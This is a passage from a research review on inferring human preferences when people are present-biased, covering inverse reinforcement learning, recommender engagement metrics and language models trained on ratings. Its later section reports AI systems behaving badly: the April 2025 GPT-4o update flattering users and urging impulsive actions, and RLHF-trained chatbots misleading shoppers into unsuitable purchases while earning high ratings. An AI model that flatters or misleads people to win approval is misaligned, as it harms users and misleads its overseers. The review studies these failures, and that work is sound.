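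Time inconsistency did surprisingly little harm when people made no random errors. The exact planner obtained 96.1 per cent even though it wrongly assumed that naive people were rational. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming rationality works when the person eventually reaches the best square, because the learner then only needs to go there and stay. The grids may therefore understate the harm from present bias, which would be greater in a world where most trips end at a nearby temptation. Most of the damage came from random errors that the learner didn't account for. The same planner obtained only 8.7 per cent when the person made random errors but had no other bias.

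The network's inaccuracy also lowered its score. For a perfectly rational person, the exact planner obtained 98.1 per cent and the learner with known rewards 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the people without noise, but not for the noisy discounters. Comparing the learner with an exact planner that assumes noisy rationality would be fairer for the noisy discounters, but the paper reports no results for such a planner.

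The experiments also show that a learner can predict behaviour well and still infer useless rewards. When the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together without first making the network plan optimally, it predicted 71 per cent of naive people's actions on new maps with the same rewards, the best result of any learner for those people. Yet acting on its inferred rewards obtained only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, about as much as acting on randomly chosen rewards. The planner and reward function it learned fitted the behaviour when combined, but the reward function was useless on its own.

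### The wrong bias and the wrong amount of it

Chan and colleagues asked how much a learner could gain from having the correct model of a person's bias, without the errors a neural network would introduce. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. Their main measure was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward. Lower is better, and a learner that assigns equal probability to four possible rewards has a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386.

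One of their examples shows why assuming noisy rationality can be worse than learning nothing. A person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. The learner assumes that the person considered both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, whereas a learner that ignored the trip would have remained undecided.

However, the learner's model of the person doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong amount did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than one that made no allowance for it. This was true when the simulated person ignored everything after a fixed number of steps and the learner assumed a low exponential discount factor, and also when the two were swapped.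 A rough estimate of k might therefore be good enough for a system that observes a dieter, provided that hyperbolic discounting is roughly the right explanation.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic under one of four possible rewards, each giving a different weight to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as guessing evenly among them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if the reward gave speed enough weight. Whether the driver overtook was therefore evidence about the reward, and the log loss fell to 0.690, compared with 0.824 for a driver who planned five steps ahead.

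These numbers match those obtained by counting how many of the four rewards lead to overtaking. If two do, the learner can infer from the behaviour which pair contains the true reward, leaving an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the average loss is 0.824. A second inference method also did better at three steps, where the inferred reward closely resembled the true one, than at seven, where it did not. But the practical difference was smaller, since planning with the inferred reward still achieved 86 per cent of the possible return at seven steps, compared with 94 per cent at three.

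This advantage depends on knowing how far ahead the driver looks. A learner that assumed longer planning might take the swerve as evidence of an extreme desire for speed. The result also concerns short-sightedness, which isn't the same as present bias. Skalse and Abate treat a fixed planning horizon as another discount function, with a weight of 1 up to some delay and 0 after it. Such a function can produce preference reversals, but in the opposite direction from present bias. Someone who looks four days ahead will choose 10 in three days over 15 in five, because the 15 is beyond their horizon. Two days later, both rewards are within four days, and the person prefers to wait for the 15.

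#### Whether the hyperbolic formula produces reversals

One of Chan and colleagues' eight irrationalities is called hyperbolic discounting. They define it by a formula that calculates the value of a state from the value V of the next one. Leaving out chance, the formula is

new value = (r + V)/(1 + kV),

where r is the reward on the way. If a single reward A arrives after d steps, with nothing before it, then repeating the formula gives

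value = A/(1 + kAd), or equivalently 1/value = 1/A + kd.

The ordinary hyperbola values a reward of size A at delay d as A/(1 + kd). The extra A in the denominator of A/(1 + kAd) makes larger rewards lose value faster and removes the preference reversal. Delaying two rewards by the same number of steps, D, adds kD to 1/value for both, so whichever was better before is still better.

The example of choosing 10 or waiting a day longer for 15 shows the difference. The table uses k = 0.1 for Chan and colleagues' formula and k = 1 for the ordinary hyperbola, so the 10 is worth the same under both.

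| | 10 today | 15 tomorrow | 10 in ten days | 15 in eleven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' formula | 10 | 6.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary hyperbola | 10 | 7.50 | 0.91 | 1.25 |

Only the ordinary hyperbola produces the reversal. With Chan and colleagues' formula, the person prefers the 10 in both cases. Their results for this irrationality therefore concern an impatience that grows with the size of the reward, and don't show how well a learner handles the preference reversals in choices like these.

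The formula comes from earlier work by William Alexander and Joshua Brown. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) explain in *Discounting of reward sequences* that the original formula divides kV by the size of the expected reward to stop larger rewards from losing value faster. For a single reward, this correction restores the ordinary hyperbola.

Zarr and colleagues also tested the corrected formula on people. They asked 25 participants, nearly all students, to choose between an immediate sum and delayed payments, usually three of $1,000 each. The first payment came between 3 months and 7 years later, and in the spaced sequences the others followed at intervals of 1 or 5 years. The corrected formula still implies that payments in a sequence raise each other's value. A simpler model, which discounts each payment separately and adds up the results as Evans and colleagues' planner does, generally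 fitted the answers better. The money was hypothetical and the answers varied a lot, but the result gives some support to writing the delay into the planner explicitly.

### Inferring the discounting when the reward is known

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* presents a method that infers a person's discounting from when they switch actions. The method, developed by Matthias Schultheis, Constantin Rothkopf and Heinz Koeppl, tracks time directly. They point out that formulas like the one Chan and colleagues used track time only through the size of the value, so they can't be used to recover a particular discount function from data.

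They tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, a person decides whether to spend income or invest it. In the other, a person moves a point along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away. The researchers computed when the person would switch, added random errors to those times, and checked which values of the two discounting parameters best explained the resulting times. In both tasks, the best-fitting values were close to the true ones.

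Schultheis and colleagues describe the switches as preference reversals. The simulated person thinks that something might end the task, doesn't know how likely this is, and judges the risk to be lower the longer the task goes on. The person therefore becomes more patient, spending at first and investing later. But unlike the dieter's reversal, this switch is what someone would choose if they planned the whole sequence at the start. The relative weights of future dates stay fixed as time passes, as they do after the repair that Miller and Yampolskiy proposed for an AGI.

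Switching times could also reveal the discounting of someone who restarts their hyperbolic discount curve every day, but the learner would then need a different planner, such as the naive or sophisticated one from Evans and colleagues. The method also needs a curve that falls more steeply than 1/(1 + kt) at long delays to keep the total value finite.

### From simulations to people

These simulations show whether an algorithm recovers the right reward when people plan as the programmer assumed, but not whether people do plan that way. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because real ones have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered, and because nobody can observe a person's true reward function. Researchers could ask people what they want and compare the answers with the learner's estimate, but the answers may be biased too.

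In these simulations, the programmer also decides in advance which preferences count. Shah and colleagues score a learner by how much reward an unbiased planner could collect using what the learner inferred. If the simulated person stops at a nearby doughnut shop, this counts as a mistake because the programmer gave the café a higher reward. Researchers studying a real person would have to justify calling that stop a mistake.

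Studies of real people have so far tested parts of the problem. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* fitted k and the amount of random error to repeated choices between a small sum now and a larger one later. Both estimates were very stable over time, with reliability scores of 0.93 for k and 0.91 for the error parameter, where 1 is perfect. People's choices also became less random with practice. A learner could perhaps measure someone's k with money and then use it to interpret other choices, much as Shah and colleagues' learner used maps with known rewards. But the k for money might be wrong for doughnuts, since present bias is weaker for money. Choices that always include an immediate payment also can't reveal reversals.

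Some evidence links measured discounting to behaviour outside such tests. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, followed people's progress throughout a long real task instead of recording only when they finished. Those who discounted future rewards more tended to procrastinate more. It is therefore plausible to include discounting in a model of Alice and her late paper, though a correlation between people doesn't show how much of any one person's delay discounting explains.

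*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to joint inference with real people. It uses data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps. It then estimates which mixture of these planning depths people use in each situation.

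On unseen episodes, the method's top choice matched the person's action 65 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 72 per cent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard IRL method. Allowing for limited foresight improved prediction, but a system that imitated the participants without inferring any reward did better still, at 69 per cent in the crossing task and 79 per cent on the highway.

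The evidence that the new method found better rewards is weaker. Its rewards had an average correlation with those of the standard method of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from separate training runs of the new method correlated with each other only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Changing the assumption about foresight therefore changed the inferred rewards little more than rerunning the new method did.

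Kim and colleagues also looked for links between planning depth and personality. People whose planning depth varied less tended to be more anxious, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their planning depth more when another car was close, but estimates of that change agreed poorly between training runs. Planning depths on the highway ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Planning only a few seconds ahead while driving is a limit on foresight, and is little evidence of whether someone will abandon a diet days after starting it.

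Related work still relies on simulated behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers what drivers fail to pay attention to. It uses real traffic scenes from the self-driving car company Waymo, but the researchers simulated the driving decisions.

Hyperbolic discounting may also be the wrong explanation for some of the behaviour these models are meant to capture. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, propose that people favour short-term rewards because their options are complex, not because they weigh the present and future in an inherently irrational way. If so, a learner could still fit a value of k to a dieter's choices, but its predictions might be poor when the menu changed. Offering the same dieter a short menu and a long one, with the same delays, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

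## Evidence from recommendation systems

Recommendation systems decide which post, video or song a person is shown next, and they are the most widely used systems that learn from choices people make in the moment. They record clicks, likes and viewing time, nearly all of it as it happens, and learning from such data can lead a system to infer the opposite of what a person prefers. A platform can measure how long people stay much more easily than whether they are glad they stayed.

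### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which misjudges what makes them happy because it treats longer visits as a sign of happier users. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

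Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another. Four numbers describe a visit:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
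- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.

The visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested and gains v − W per item on average. In the second, it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Each of these extra items costs W. On average,

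items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the value would be negative. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Interests the reflective self for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
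| Hooks the impulsive self | 0.67 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Hooks it more | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Hooks it more still | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish the second row from the third. Both changes doubled the length of visits, but one doubled the value to the user and the other halved it. If the platform keeps raising p, visits get longer until p reaches 0.8, where the user gains nothing, and beyond that the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only p, the content that maximises engagement leaves the reflective self with a value of zero.

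The user quits only because the reflective self is sophisticated and foresees the second phase. A naive user would still visit at p = 0.9, expecting a value of 4, but would see 11 items and end up with −5. The platform would then miss the warning that a sophisticated user gives by leaving.

More moreish content can be better for the user if it is also more enjoyable. If v = 3 + p, for example, engagement and value to the user rise together until p = 0.29, where the user does best. Engagement peaks later, at p = 0.85.

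Engagement is a good guide to value when no content is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues bound how much the user can lose under these conditions if the platform maximises engagement. If an item's moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05 and every item is worth 3, the user loses at most about 0.16 per visit.

The second condition is necessary because engagement can be misleading even when the user has no impulsive self. Suppose a platform replaces a good instructional video with a series that takes longer to get to the point. If q rises to 0.8 and v falls to 1.5, the user watches five items instead of two but gets a value of 2.5 instead of 4. This user has no present bias and makes no mistakes, but has to watch more to get what they came for.

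Even the impulsive self need not be present-biased. Kleinberg and colleagues use it to represent several psychological mechanisms, including giving too much weight to the present and consuming mindlessly. For example, a user who doesn't notice the next video starting hasn't weighed the present against the future.

### How far ahead a user must look

A user who understands the problem could try to train the algorithm by refusing tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort. In its model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm tries to maximize engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type after each response.

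One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep this person listening longer, so the algorithm favors them. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to the listener and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8. If most other people want the singer, the algorithm recommends the singer first. A listener who refuses gives up 8 now but shows that they want calm music, so they get 10 instead of 8 from then on.

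With a discount factor of γ per recommendation, refusing pays if 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time. The required horizon grows as the two options get closer in value. If the singer were worth 9.9, the listener would need a horizon of 100 recommendations, but would lose little each time by not training the algorithm. If enough users share the listener's taste and would often refuse the singer, the algorithm starts with calm music, so nobody has to refuse the singer to train it.

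Shirali then adds a button that the listener can click, at a small penalty, to show disinterest. The click reveals what they want, so they no longer have to refuse every tempting song. They still have to refuse some, because otherwise the algorithm would get more engagement by recommending the singer, even after learning their preference. The button helps less when the tempting content is more engaging. If the singer holds the listener's attention twice as long as calm music does, they can accept the singer just under half the time, and a click with a penalty of 0.4 reduces the required horizon from 5 to 3.2. If the singer holds their attention ten times as long, they can accept only about a tenth of the time, and the horizon falls only to 4.8.

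The reflective self in this model discounts exponentially, so its plans never reverse. Adding present bias makes the listener's task harder. Suppose β = 0.75 and, for simplicity, that a single refusal is enough. A naive listener compares refusing now with refusing next time. Refusing now loses 8 today and brings 10 next time, which is worth at most 7.5 today, so the listener always puts it off, however far ahead they look. They behave like Alice with her paper, except that no deadline forces them to act.

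If the listener has the button and the singer holds their attention twice as long, the listener gives up only 4.4 today, including the effort of the click. Acting now is then better than acting next time if the horizon is longer than 12 recommendations. A low-effort signal may help a present-biased user more than Shirali's result implies, because it can lead a user to act who otherwise never would.

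Few people use the controls that let them tell a platform what they want to see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. On most of the platforms, at most a few per cent of users used any control other than following an account. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as showing the control on every item. The signals are useful when people give them. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised by 3.3 per cent a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time.

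Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. A real system might treat a refusal as a sign that the listener was busy.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The most direct comparison of an engagement ranking with what users say they want is an audit of Twitter, now called X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them more tweets like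 each one.

The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Participants slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 SD), and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD).

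The preference of 0.06 SD looks small next to the ranking's effect on how much people use the site. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and those users saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. The figures have different units, so comparing them can't establish how much of the extra use was unwanted. They do suggest that use can rise a lot even if people say they value what they see only slightly more. But the overall preference is still positive, so the audit doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

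The audit also did not test for present bias, because it compared two sets of tweets rather than two choices by the same person at different times. The sample was younger and more Democratic-leaning than Twitter's users as a whole, and the researchers examined each feed at a single moment.

### Ranking by surveys and return visits

A platform that can't observe value directly might use later signals, such as whether people keep coming back (retention). Ranking by predicted engagement already does well on this measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms keep some users on chronological feeds for long periods, and that these users spend less time and return less often. In 2020 experiments, largely chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months.

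But some changes that reduce engagement at first increase it later. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Platforms typically test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. If either company had stopped its test that early, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the long-term effect.

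Present bias could explain both reversals, if people click on junk in the moment but gradually stop visiting on reflection. Ordinary disappointment could also explain them. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline may expect a good article and need a few bad ones to learn not to trust the feed, without any change in their preferences.

Other experiments add survey answers to the ranking. Since few people answer surveys, a platform trains a model to predict what each user would have said about each item. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items. Several said the predictions from at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

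In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users of a large social media platform, straight after a video, how likely they were to return for more posts like it. A model that used data on users' behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day was 78 per cent accurate. Adding their answers raised its accuracy to 83 per cent, while adding answers about whether the video was worth their time left it at 78 per cent.

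They then ranked videos partly by the predicted answers to the question about returning. In a 14-day randomised test, this raised sessions per user by 0.030 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.026. Complaints fell by more, with 2.6 per cent fewer "not interested" responses and 1.36 per cent less reported content. The survey signal seems to have improved the feed without reducing visits, although two weeks is too short to detect a reversal like Facebook's.

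Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar change, using a survey in which viewers rated how well a video matched their interests. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Meta says that retention also improved but gives no figure. Better ratings are expected from a system trained to predict them, so the rise in engagement is more informative. It suggests that the old ranking was missing videos that people both wanted and would watch.

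Even so, return visits do not measure what people want on reflection. The naive user in the two-self example returns every time and loses 5 on each visit. Someone with a habit they regret might truthfully answer that they are very likely to come back. "Worth your time" answers did not predict next-day return, which is a reason to suspect that the two questions measure different things. A platform that ranks by predicted return is still optimising use, but over a longer period.

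### Other explanations for the gap

People may also describe the person they would like to be. A viewer can ask for documentaries in a survey and never want to watch one. Survey answers depend on wording too. Participants in the workshop often got different results when they asked whether a post made the respondent angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Cunningham and colleagues mention a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose the question "is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. If so, the question partly measured what the company already wanted to demote.

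Reflective answers can also be biased. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see similar tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The pool was tiny and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with more posts to choose from might find civil ones by opponents that people would welcome. Still, people's preference for their own side seems partly deliberate, and ranking by stated preferences would preserve it.

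A gap can also arise because an action means something different from what the algorithm assumes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 X users in the United States in 2024. They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30). But among these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values the person ranked lower (a correlation of −0.15).

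Likes and reposts correlated with people's values, at 0.22 to 0.41 depending on the action and the party, but replies had almost no correlation with them (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Because people often reply to argue, an algorithm with such weights could treat an angry reply as evidence that the person wants more posts like the one they answered. This error can occur without time-inconsistent preferences, since the person may fully stand by the reply.

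This explanation fits the hostile political tweets in the earlier audit well, probably better than present bias does. But the evidence on replies is limited, because they made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement and the data with value labels contained 961 engagement events from 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

Poor prediction may explain some of the gap. When Meta checked its older rules for identifying a user's interests against survey answers, only 48.3 per cent of the videos the rules picked out were good matches. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent. An algorithm that guesses wrong half the time will show people things they don't want even if their preferences are consistent over time.

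Several tests could separate these explanations:

- **Binding choices in advance.** A platform could ask people on Monday to choose Saturday's feed, deliver that feed, and let a random half of them change it on Saturday. If people ask for documentaries in a survey but don't choose them on Monday, the survey answer was aspirational. If they choose documentaries on Monday and switch on Saturday, that is a preference reversal, provided that nothing they learned in between explains it.
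- **Reminders to take a break.** Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a break gives the reflective self a chance to leave. Users who are stuck in the second phase should go, while those working through a slow instructional series should stay. A reminder could also separate mindlessness from present bias. Someone who had lost track of time will stop once they notice, whereas a present-biased person may read the reminder, remember the plan to stop, and watch one more.
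- **Ignoring replies.** If arguments cause most of the gap, it should shrink when the ranking gives replies no weight. If present bias causes it, the gap should remain in a ranking based on viewing time.
- **Surveys at different delays.** A question that appears straight after a video reaches people in the same mood in which they watched it. Asking some of them the next day would show whether their verdict changes with distance.

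Platforms already have some of the data for a rougher check. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if satisfaction first rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. If visits get longer while fewer people come, moreishness is again a likely cause. Platforms can also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the third row of the first table, for example, the user wanted two items and saw four. However, zero difference would be a poor target, since a platform could achieve it by driving everyone away.

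## Evidence from language models trained on human ratings

Chatbot developers can ask people what they think of an answer, whereas video platforms mostly have to guess what people want from what they watch. Ratings should therefore be closer than clicks to what people want on reflection. But raters usually rate an answer right after reading it, before acting on it, so they can only judge how good it looks at that point.

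### Ignorance and present bias

Suppose a chatbot recommends the doughnut from the earlier examples, which gives a pleasure of 4 and a harm of 7 a day later. A rater who doesn't know about the harm scores the advice at 4. A rater who knows about the harm but discounts it by 1/(1 + t) scores it at 0.5. If delay doesn't matter, the advice leaves both raters worse off by 3. Both approve of it anyway, but only the informed rater is present-biased.

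Telling the ignorant rater about the harm lowers their score to −3. The present-biased rater already knows about the harm, and their score would change only if they were asked at another time. For example, they would give the advice 4/8 − 7/9 = −0.28 if asked a week ahead.

Collecting ratings afterwards can correct both errors, but it may introduce another. The morning after, the rater feels the harm and only remembers the pleasure, so the score may be too low. Someone still aching from an exercise plan may also rate it more harshly than they would a month later. Present bias plausibly explains a fall in a rating over time only if the rater knew at the start how things would turn out.

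### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

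A few days earlier, OpenAI had written in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

The episode shows that immediate approval can mislead a developer badly enough to require a withdrawal, but it is weaker evidence of present bias. OpenAI published no later ratings from the people who had clicked thumbs-up, so we don't know whether they changed their minds. Someone who liked hearing that a bad business plan was brilliant may simply have believed it. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

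### Rating the outcome instead of the answer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF rewards a model for raising people's expectations, because a rater's forecast of the outcome depends on what the model has just told them. They tested an alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters rate a response after seeing its consequences. A language model simulates these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

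In the main test, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each product, while the shopper has to ask about them. Buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 gives a utility of 0.67.

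Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as both the rater and the simulator. With immediate ratings and one common training method, Llama-2-7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average utility was −0.71. At least 71 per cent of them must therefore have bought something unsuitable. With simulated outcomes, the average rating fell to 0.41 and average utility rose to 0.18. Tests with restaurant and course recommendations gave similar results.

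The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
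| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular before the outcome, so a developer comparing their immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

Participants lowered their ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 because they learned that the chatbot had misled them, not because their preferences had reversed. The researchers had given each shopper requirements to meet, so what the shopper wanted was known, and the experiment could clearly measure the harm from ignorance. It can't show whether hindsight would also help someone who knows the consequences and discounts them.

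The method also carries a risk because its simulated outcomes can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a rater's if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, shoppers still benefited, with a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated them.

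That is encouraging, but checking whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than predicting how a diet will affect someone's health. Even if flattery can't change a simulator's predictions, they can still be wrong in the same direction every time. If the simulator leaves out a harm that takes years to appear, training won't penalize the chatbot for causing it.

The length of the simulation matters for the same reason. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N further steps, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

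γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. The proof takes the person's utility to be an exponentially discounted sum, so it doesn't cover people whose preferences reverse. Reading about a simulated regret may also move a present-biased rater less than feeling it would.

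### Following users for a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied people's real experience instead of using a simulator. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, or inclined to act like a friend, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

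In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, as participants came to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the others more. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use for training, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. People still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging after a month, but a developer relying on ratings from the first session would have overestimated that advantage almost threefold.

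Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the colder ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health. They left people an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in finding AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of participants became more attached to the AI while liking it less.

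If people keep wanting something they enjoy less, that is a reason to distrust return visits as a measure of benefit. But it differs from present bias, which exaggerates the value of an immediate pleasure, because here the immediate pleasure was fading. The researchers also scheduled the conversations, so participants didn't have to choose each day between talking to the AI and doing what they had planned. To test for reversals, researchers could let participants decide in advance how often to talk, then see whether they kept to that decision.

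### Raters who change their answers

People give different answers to the same question even without a new experience in between. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as the years of life they stood to gain and how much they drank. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session.

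Participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

Fixed preferences could produce figures like these. Under noisy rationality with α = 1, someone who values one patient 1.4 more than the other picks the less preferred patient 20 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent of the time if the difference is 2.8. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes aren't just random, partly because people changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult, but noisy rationality predicts that too. Better evidence of real change is that models of the same person agreed less when they were based on sessions further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

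The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. These personal networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but this model did worse than the personal networks in every group. For the unstable group, the personal networks also tended to make more errors the longer it had been since training.

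Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. A developer would want to keep the later answers if participants had worked out what mattered and the earlier ones if they were tired, but the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

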